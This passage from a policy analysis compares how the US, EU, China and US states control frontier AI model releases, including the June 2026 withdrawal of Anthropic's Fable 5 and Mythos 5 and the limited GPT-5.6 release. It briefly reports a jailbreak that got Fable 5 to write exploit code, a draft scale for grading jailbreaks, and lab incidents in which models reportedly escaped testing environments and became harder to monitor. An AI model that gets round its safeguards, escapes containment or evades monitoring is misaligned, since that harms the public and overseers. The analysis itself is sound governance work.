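Like private auditors, government testers in the United States and Britain mostly work by agreement. Neither country has a national law that requires AI developers to get permission before releasing a model. In June 2026, though, the American government kept two companies' newest models from most of their customers, first with an order and then with a request.

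### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can put new duties on companies only where a statute already allows this. The Federal Register (2026) contains the full text, with the rules on frontier models in section 3.

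Section 3(a) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models reach that level after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Only cyber capabilities count, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

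Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect confidential information and intellectual property.
3. Choose, together with the government, which trusted partners get early access.

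Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer couldn't use it to make the government finish a review within 30 days.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to partners, not before release to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or set terms for anyone else's access. It also does not limit how long partners may have exclusive access to a model, so in principle the partner stage could last indefinitely.

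The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is positioned to catch mistakes. It suggests that research centres already working for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the government still makes the final decision. The agencies may also be short of staff. According to the Brennan Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies responsible for the tests, has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials.

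Secrecy about the threshold for review is harder to justify than secrecy about the test questions. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the US government published the key lengths at which export controls on encryption applied but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar public threshold for AI would let developers predict whether their models would face a review without learning anything useful about the test.

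### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit over government records, this took 90 minutes.

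Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test those safeguards before release, along with private testers and Anthropic's own staff. Together they had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

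The order came in response to a report from Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

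Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its older and smaller Haiku 4.5. If models already on the market could do what Fable did, the Amazon finding was very weak evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. The government has not published its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it had other grounds.

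Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

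On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which referred to an official evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now posed. DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, he linked the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

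In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work. The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards, because neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act on one. The draft has four criteria:

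- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. Such a scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them low.

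### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it, according to a source.

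OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the announcement, in which the company said it was starting this way at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

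| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A licence requirement under export law | A request from two White House offices |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reported reason | A way round Fable's safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Who had access in the meantime | No customers at first; some American organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | A small group of partners known to the government |
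| How long it lasted | 19 days | 12 days, from preview to clearance |
| What ended it | New safeguards, promises of cooperation and a letter withdrawing the controls | A clearance, with no published reasons |

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to discuss it. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

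Some companies had already influenced the text. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. Companies that haven't seen the rules can't plan for them as their larger competitors can.

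Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It argued that the delay mattered because the government might apply the secret rules to every new model, and several models would then be released under those rules before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of a related scheme for sharing information on software vulnerabilities, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

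The government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October and an accompanying index of 30 records totaling 60 pages. One of them, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, is being withheld under three exemptions in the act, for classified information, material that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal government documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

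At least two of these exemptions look open to challenge. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes an official who, when asked in August about publishing the framework, implied that it was unclassified. The government had also shown it to companies, which makes it harder to describe as an internal document. Officials may have classified the text later, or only part of it may be secret, although according to the letter they can't reasonably separate out any part for release. In early November 2026 the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had joined, or what happened after 30 days.

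### How a voluntary process can bind

In June the American government had no general right to approve AI releases, but two leading developers did what it wanted, and it had several ways to put pressure on them. This was nearly the opposite of the situation Aghion and Tirole described, in which someone with the right to decide may have little control in practice.

Because only the government can run its classified benchmark, a developer can't check in advance whether its model will be covered, and will struggle to dispute a result it can't reproduce. Passing may also have commercial value, since De Mooy suggests the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them advertise that a model had completed the review.

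*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the June order. The act lets the Commerce Department notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national, including those in the United States. For an online service that can't sort its users by nationality, this amounts to an order to shut down. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review knows that it could receive such a letter the same day.

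The government could also use its contracts to press companies to take part in testing. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after a dispute over a contract for classified systems. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in May that officials were looking for a way around a ban on government use of Anthropic's products so that agencies could use Mythos. These events show that the government is willing to use its purchasing power against an AI company, but not that it has made participation in the testing framework a condition of contracts. According to Campus Technology, the administration has not confirmed any such condition.

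The government may not need to make an explicit threat if companies already fear retaliation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Anthropic as the public example of what the American government can do. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to its competitor two weeks before it limited its own release. But one of Axios's sources said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation.

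The Just Security essay on the order argues that the leading developers also benefit, because they get to help write the rules and choose the partners, which could protect them from smaller competitors. On this view, they may even prefer informal dealings with the White House to a law. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that both Anthropic and OpenAI disliked case-by-case decisions and wanted the administration to codify a process. Anthropic also said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with fair and clear procedures. Companies may want clear rules for their own releases and also benefit when those rules are hard for others to meet.

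### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration denies that it approves models. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports a White House official's response that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. In Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, an official says that decisions on release timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The text of the order supports this account, and in strictly legal terms OpenAI was free to refuse.

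The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". It argues that although no single step created a licence, the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. It is especially worried about favouritism, because without published criteria a president could let one party's organisations use a new model before an election and exclude the other's, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

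People who want less regulation also objected. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that the country was abandoning a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

The "de facto licensing" description fits the events of June 2026 well. Lutnick wanted approval from across the government, OpenAI waited, and a clearance followed. It is less clear whether the system still works this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since without a public dispute, which could mean that the reviews are light or that the companies now make changes before anyone has to insist. An outsider would need the framework and a record of its decisions to know which explanation is right.

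Both methods raise legal doubts. The voluntary framework cites no statute, which matters little as long as it stays voluntary. The Just Security essay on the order predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to make the framework compulsory without one. The export controls were based on a statute, but its power to send private letters concerns weapons of mass destruction, and finding flaws in software is very different from the usual cases. No court has ruled on this use of the power, because Anthropic complied and the government withdrew the letter 18 days later. A request like the one to OpenAI may be even harder to challenge, since the company agreed to it.

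The lack of a deadline could cause problems even if the government acts in good faith. In Henry and Ottaviani's theory, both the developer and the regulator do worse when the regulator can keep asking for more evidence than when it commits to a standard. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. The government would also have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. None of these rules would require the government to reveal the test.

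### Two institutes that test by agreement

CAISI and AISI were testing unreleased models well before the order. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release (*OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, Communications of the ACM). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements had been updated (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

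The agreements let CAISI look for faults while developers can still fix them easily, but give it no right to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. It identifies similar gaps in the new order, because a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find a serious risk.

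CAISI's place in the new system is uncertain. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the government may be learning more about new models but sharing less with the public.

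AISI has a similar role in Britain. It has tested several of Anthropic's models, and in April 2026 it published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. It also depends on developers' consent, which one developer withheld in September.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report by Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia that comparable American organisations did get access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release tests of a model. British officials thought Anthropic was aligning itself with the Trump administration and feared other American companies would become more protectionist too.

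Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at the time. One possible reason is that Executive Order 14409 gives the American government 30 days with a model before it goes to "other trusted partners". If a foreign testing institute counts as such a partner, American agencies go first, and a developer in a hurry might launch the model before anyone else can test it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished framework goes further and bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI may not be allowed to read the framework, in which case it can't plan for such a rule.

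AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 by opening a customer account, as it could have with an ordinary commercial model after launch, because the model was available only to partners that Anthropic had approved. As a public body with experienced staff and a record of testing earlier versions, AISI was in a better position than most outsiders to insist on access, but it had no legal power to require it. It did test a version of Mythos 5.2 before that model's release in November. CAISI's agreements give it no more power than AISI has to compel a developer, but CAISI is part of the department that sent Anthropic the letter in June.

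## Legal power over release in the European Union and China

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the European Commission can demand documents or model access from a developer and fine it for refusing. China goes further by requiring developers of chatbots and other generative AI services for the public to complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch.

### Four powers in the EU's AI Act

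The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Some duties cover only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. They don't need permission to release a model, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, so the Commission may hear of a large model before its release.

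The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the four articles that give the Commission power over general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When | What it owes the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance, or when its scientific panel makes a well-founded request | The legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines |
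| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through appointed experts | When the information under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Reasons for requesting access, a deadline and a warning about fines |
| 93 | Require compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | When "necessary and appropriate" | Reasons and a hearing, under general EU rules on product safety |
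| 101 | Impose a fine | After a deliberate or negligent breach of the Act, or a failure to comply with one of the other three powers | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

Under Article 91 of the European Commission's text, the Commission can ask a developer for documents without suspecting wrongdoing. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but doesn't have to.

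An evaluation has a higher threshold. Under Article 92, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and must have one of the two reasons in the table. It can then request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to take a model off the market. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, although these measures are more drastic. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The developer can avoid an order by offering commitments on systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

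Under the article, the Commission may "request" these measures. The main penalty for ignoring a request is a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If withdrawing its model from Europe would cost it €100 million a month, keeping the model on sale for more than six months would be worth more than the maximum fine. The Commission might be able to fine it again for continuing. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would accumulate for as long as the developer refused, but it does not clearly authorise them.

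### Rules on access and urgent bans

In July the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed procedural rules. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the systems that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. This is deeper than most of the access outside evaluators have obtained by agreement. The Commission can also specify how fast the access must be, so that a developer can't obstruct an evaluation with a slow connection.

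It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Bucknall and colleagues worried that developers could learn an evaluator's test questions by watching her work, which this rule directly addresses.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR has had agreements with several developers during that time, but the rules don't automatically exclude it for this. The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

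The regulation also lets the Commission stop a release in an emergency. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had fully complied with the Act, though the Commission could often argue that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks.

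The Commission's power to impose interim bans may be open to legal challenge. The AI Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fining procedures, but those provisions don't mention interim bans. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, and that an interim order only does so sooner. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to base any fine on the underlying breach.

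### A developer's rights

Before the Commission restricts a model, the developer has rights under a general EU regulation on product safety, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That regulation requires the authority to state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow at least ten working days for a reply.

In the fining procedure under the July rules, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets redacted. Normally, only the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file unredacted, and they can't pass on what they read. A developer might therefore have to answer evidence that its own engineers can't examine.

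The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. An information request, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate draft from October, under which six steps would restart the period, with a similar ten-year cap.

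The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul an order restricting its model. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. A case can take years, so if the model's successor is due in a few months, the decision on suspension could matter more than the final ruling.

### The scientific panel

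The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for its *AI Scientific Panel*, which advises the AI Office. The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", which it can issue under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), issuing one requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

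An alert from the panel gives the Office a reason to evaluate a model, but the Office can decide not to act. The panel is therefore weaker than the auditor in the earlier comparison of arrangements, whose findings trigger a regulator's power. The panel also depends on others for much of its evidence. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but can't demand that information itself. Individual members can get more direct access to a model if the Commission appoints them as evaluators.

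### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it meets its legal duties by other means.

A signatory whose model has systemic risk must normally test the model itself and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the required assessment. It may also skip it if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer makes that decision and chooses the evaluator, so the Code has the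 weakness that Gujarat removed when it stopped factories from choosing their auditors.

After release, signatories must also give some outside researchers free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, to study its risks. Signatories can't train on the researchers' tests without permission.

Signatories send the AI Office several kinds of evidence:

- **Safety framework.** The Office receives the developer's general rules for assessing and reducing risk within five business days of their adoption.
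- **Model report.** This covers the tests, the safeguards, any reports by external evaluators and the reasons for going ahead. It is due by the time of release, although a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days.
- **Incident reports.** The first is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

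The Office therefore gets much more information than the public, but it may not receive the full model report until the day the model is released, or three weeks later. It can't do much with the report before release unless the developer sends it early.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the Office's planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission discussed the system with experts from 19 organisations in July. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A poor score could make an evaluation less useful for proving compliance, which would discourage developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

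A workshop planned for January 2027 will cover evaluators who work inside a developer, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should disclose if a redaction affects its conclusions. METR and the developers have so far settled these questions by contract.

### The first four months of enforcement

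The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

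*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests. One set concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency.

The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic were the Office's first difficult cases. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

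The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories call on the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. They object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

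By early December, formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore used only the first of its four powers.

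The Act is hard to apply to the incidents because they happened during internal testing, and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but lawyers dispute this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If the courts read the Act narrowly, the Commission could act on the released versions of the models, but not on the internal use that led to the break-ins.

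### How a Chinese service gets its filing number

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply once a service is offered to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The measures do not cover companies that only use a model internally or offer it only abroad.

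The procedure has four main stages:

1. The developer assesses its own service, or hires another organisation to do it, and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the local office of the CAC, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. The local office tests the service and may ask for changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the application. If it agrees, the service receives a filing number and appears on a public list.

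A company that builds an app on an already filed model can usually use a simpler registration with the local office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 filed services, and local offices had registered another 105 apps.

The authorities can refuse to complete a filing, and a service that needs one can't lawfully launch without it. So although the filing is officially not a licence, it works much like approval regulation.

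### Question banks and pass rates

Developers follow a national standard in the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and replaced a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials use it to judge applications. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of others' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

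| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
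| Questions it should not refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The largest question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the developer can choose how to distribute the remaining 870. A developer that wants to pass easily could use them for topics its model handles well.

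The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The service must answer nearly all the questions in that bank, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. It must therefore distinguish acceptable questions about political subjects from unacceptable ones.

These pass rates suit tests for frequent, fairly small faults. With 300 questions, the refusal test allows 15 failures. A service that wrongly answers 3 per cent of such questions would pass about 98 per cent of the time, while one that wrongly answers 7 per cent would pass about 10 per cent of the time, so the test separates careful services from careless ones reasonably well. But a 90 per cent pass rate would be far too low for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since one useful answer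 might cause a disaster.

The standard does not set a comparable test for dangerous abilities. The 2024 document lists long-term dangers that developers should pay attention to, such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but sets no pass rates for them. A Chinese developer could therefore complete every test in the table without learning whether its model can break into a company's network.

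The developer also writes the question banks and grades the answers in its own assessment. It can adjust the model until it passes, as the developer in the earlier example did with a regulator's hidden test, but it doesn't need to infer anything from the scores. The local office's own tests are a better check because the developer doesn't control the questions. The CAC does not publish these tests, so outsiders can't tell how difficult they are or how much they vary between provinces.

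### Refusals and delays

The CAC publishes a list of services that have completed the process, but not of those it has refused, so nobody outside the agency can calculate a refusal rate. Some companies may also withdraw or change their product before an official refusal.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with many questions about political subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked other developers for advice, adjusted the model and passed on its second attempt, after a process lasting months. This account shows that officials can hold up a service without telling its developer exactly what to fix. However, it comes from one person and an early period of the system, and the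 hundreds of later filings show that delay does not generally prevent release.

### The two systems compared

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| When the regulator acts | Mostly after release; earlier if an urgent interim order is possible | Before a service opens to the public, and afterwards if problems appear |
| Who writes the test | The developer and its chosen evaluators; the AI Office or its experts in an official evaluation | The state sets the risks and pass rates; the developer writes its question banks; local officials add their own tests |
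| Who holds the results | The developer; the AI Office receives reports and can demand more | The developer and the CAC |
| What the regulator can stop | A model's availability on the EU market | A public service in mainland China |
| How a developer can challenge a decision | A reply to the Commission, then the EU courts | Administrative review or a lawsuit in principle; talks with officials and a new application in practice |

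The developer loses revenue when a Chinese local office delays, whereas the public is usually left exposed to risk when the AI Office does. The Commission could use its interim power to make the developer bear the consequences of delay instead, but only if officials learn enough before the release to justify using that power.

The tests also differ in what the regulator needs to know. Chinese officials can question a chatbot and judge its answers against rules the state has written, which requires little of the access an evaluator needs to find a hidden ability. The AI Office has to judge risks that have no agreed pass marks, and its right to employee-level access will help only if it has people who can use it. Its appointed experts could supply some of that skill if they are independent enough of the developers.

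Neither the European Commission nor the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission can order a developer to stop offering the files, and the CAC can shut down a service that runs on them if the service has not been filed with it.

A developer has much stronger rights to contest a regulator's decision in the European Union than in China. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, and an independent court can examine them. In China, a company can in principle ask a higher authority to review an administrative decision, or sue. But the CAC also regulates much of a technology company's other business, so a developer has good reason to change the model and reapply rather than challenge a decision. An unexplained delay is also harder to contest than a written refusal, because there may be no formal decision to bring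 before a court.

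## American state laws and bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that mostly require developers to publish and report information. None of these laws lets regulators hold back a model the way the European Commission and the CAC can. Several proposals in Congress would go further. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

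### Three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare the two and find them nearly identical. A large frontier developer must do four things:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days
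- publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it
- send officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, and within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

Unlike New York's law, California's also protects employees who report dangers. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the developer to officials, but the developer doesn't need their approval.

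Both states receive summaries instead of the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries independently. If the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier, had reported the model's first score of 35 per cent, officials could not have discovered the broken tasks or the refusals.

Illinois's SB 315 (2026) partly solves this by requiring a yearly outside audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three laws as enacted. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. A state can penalise a developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, but it can't stop a release because a report contains bad news.

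### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover
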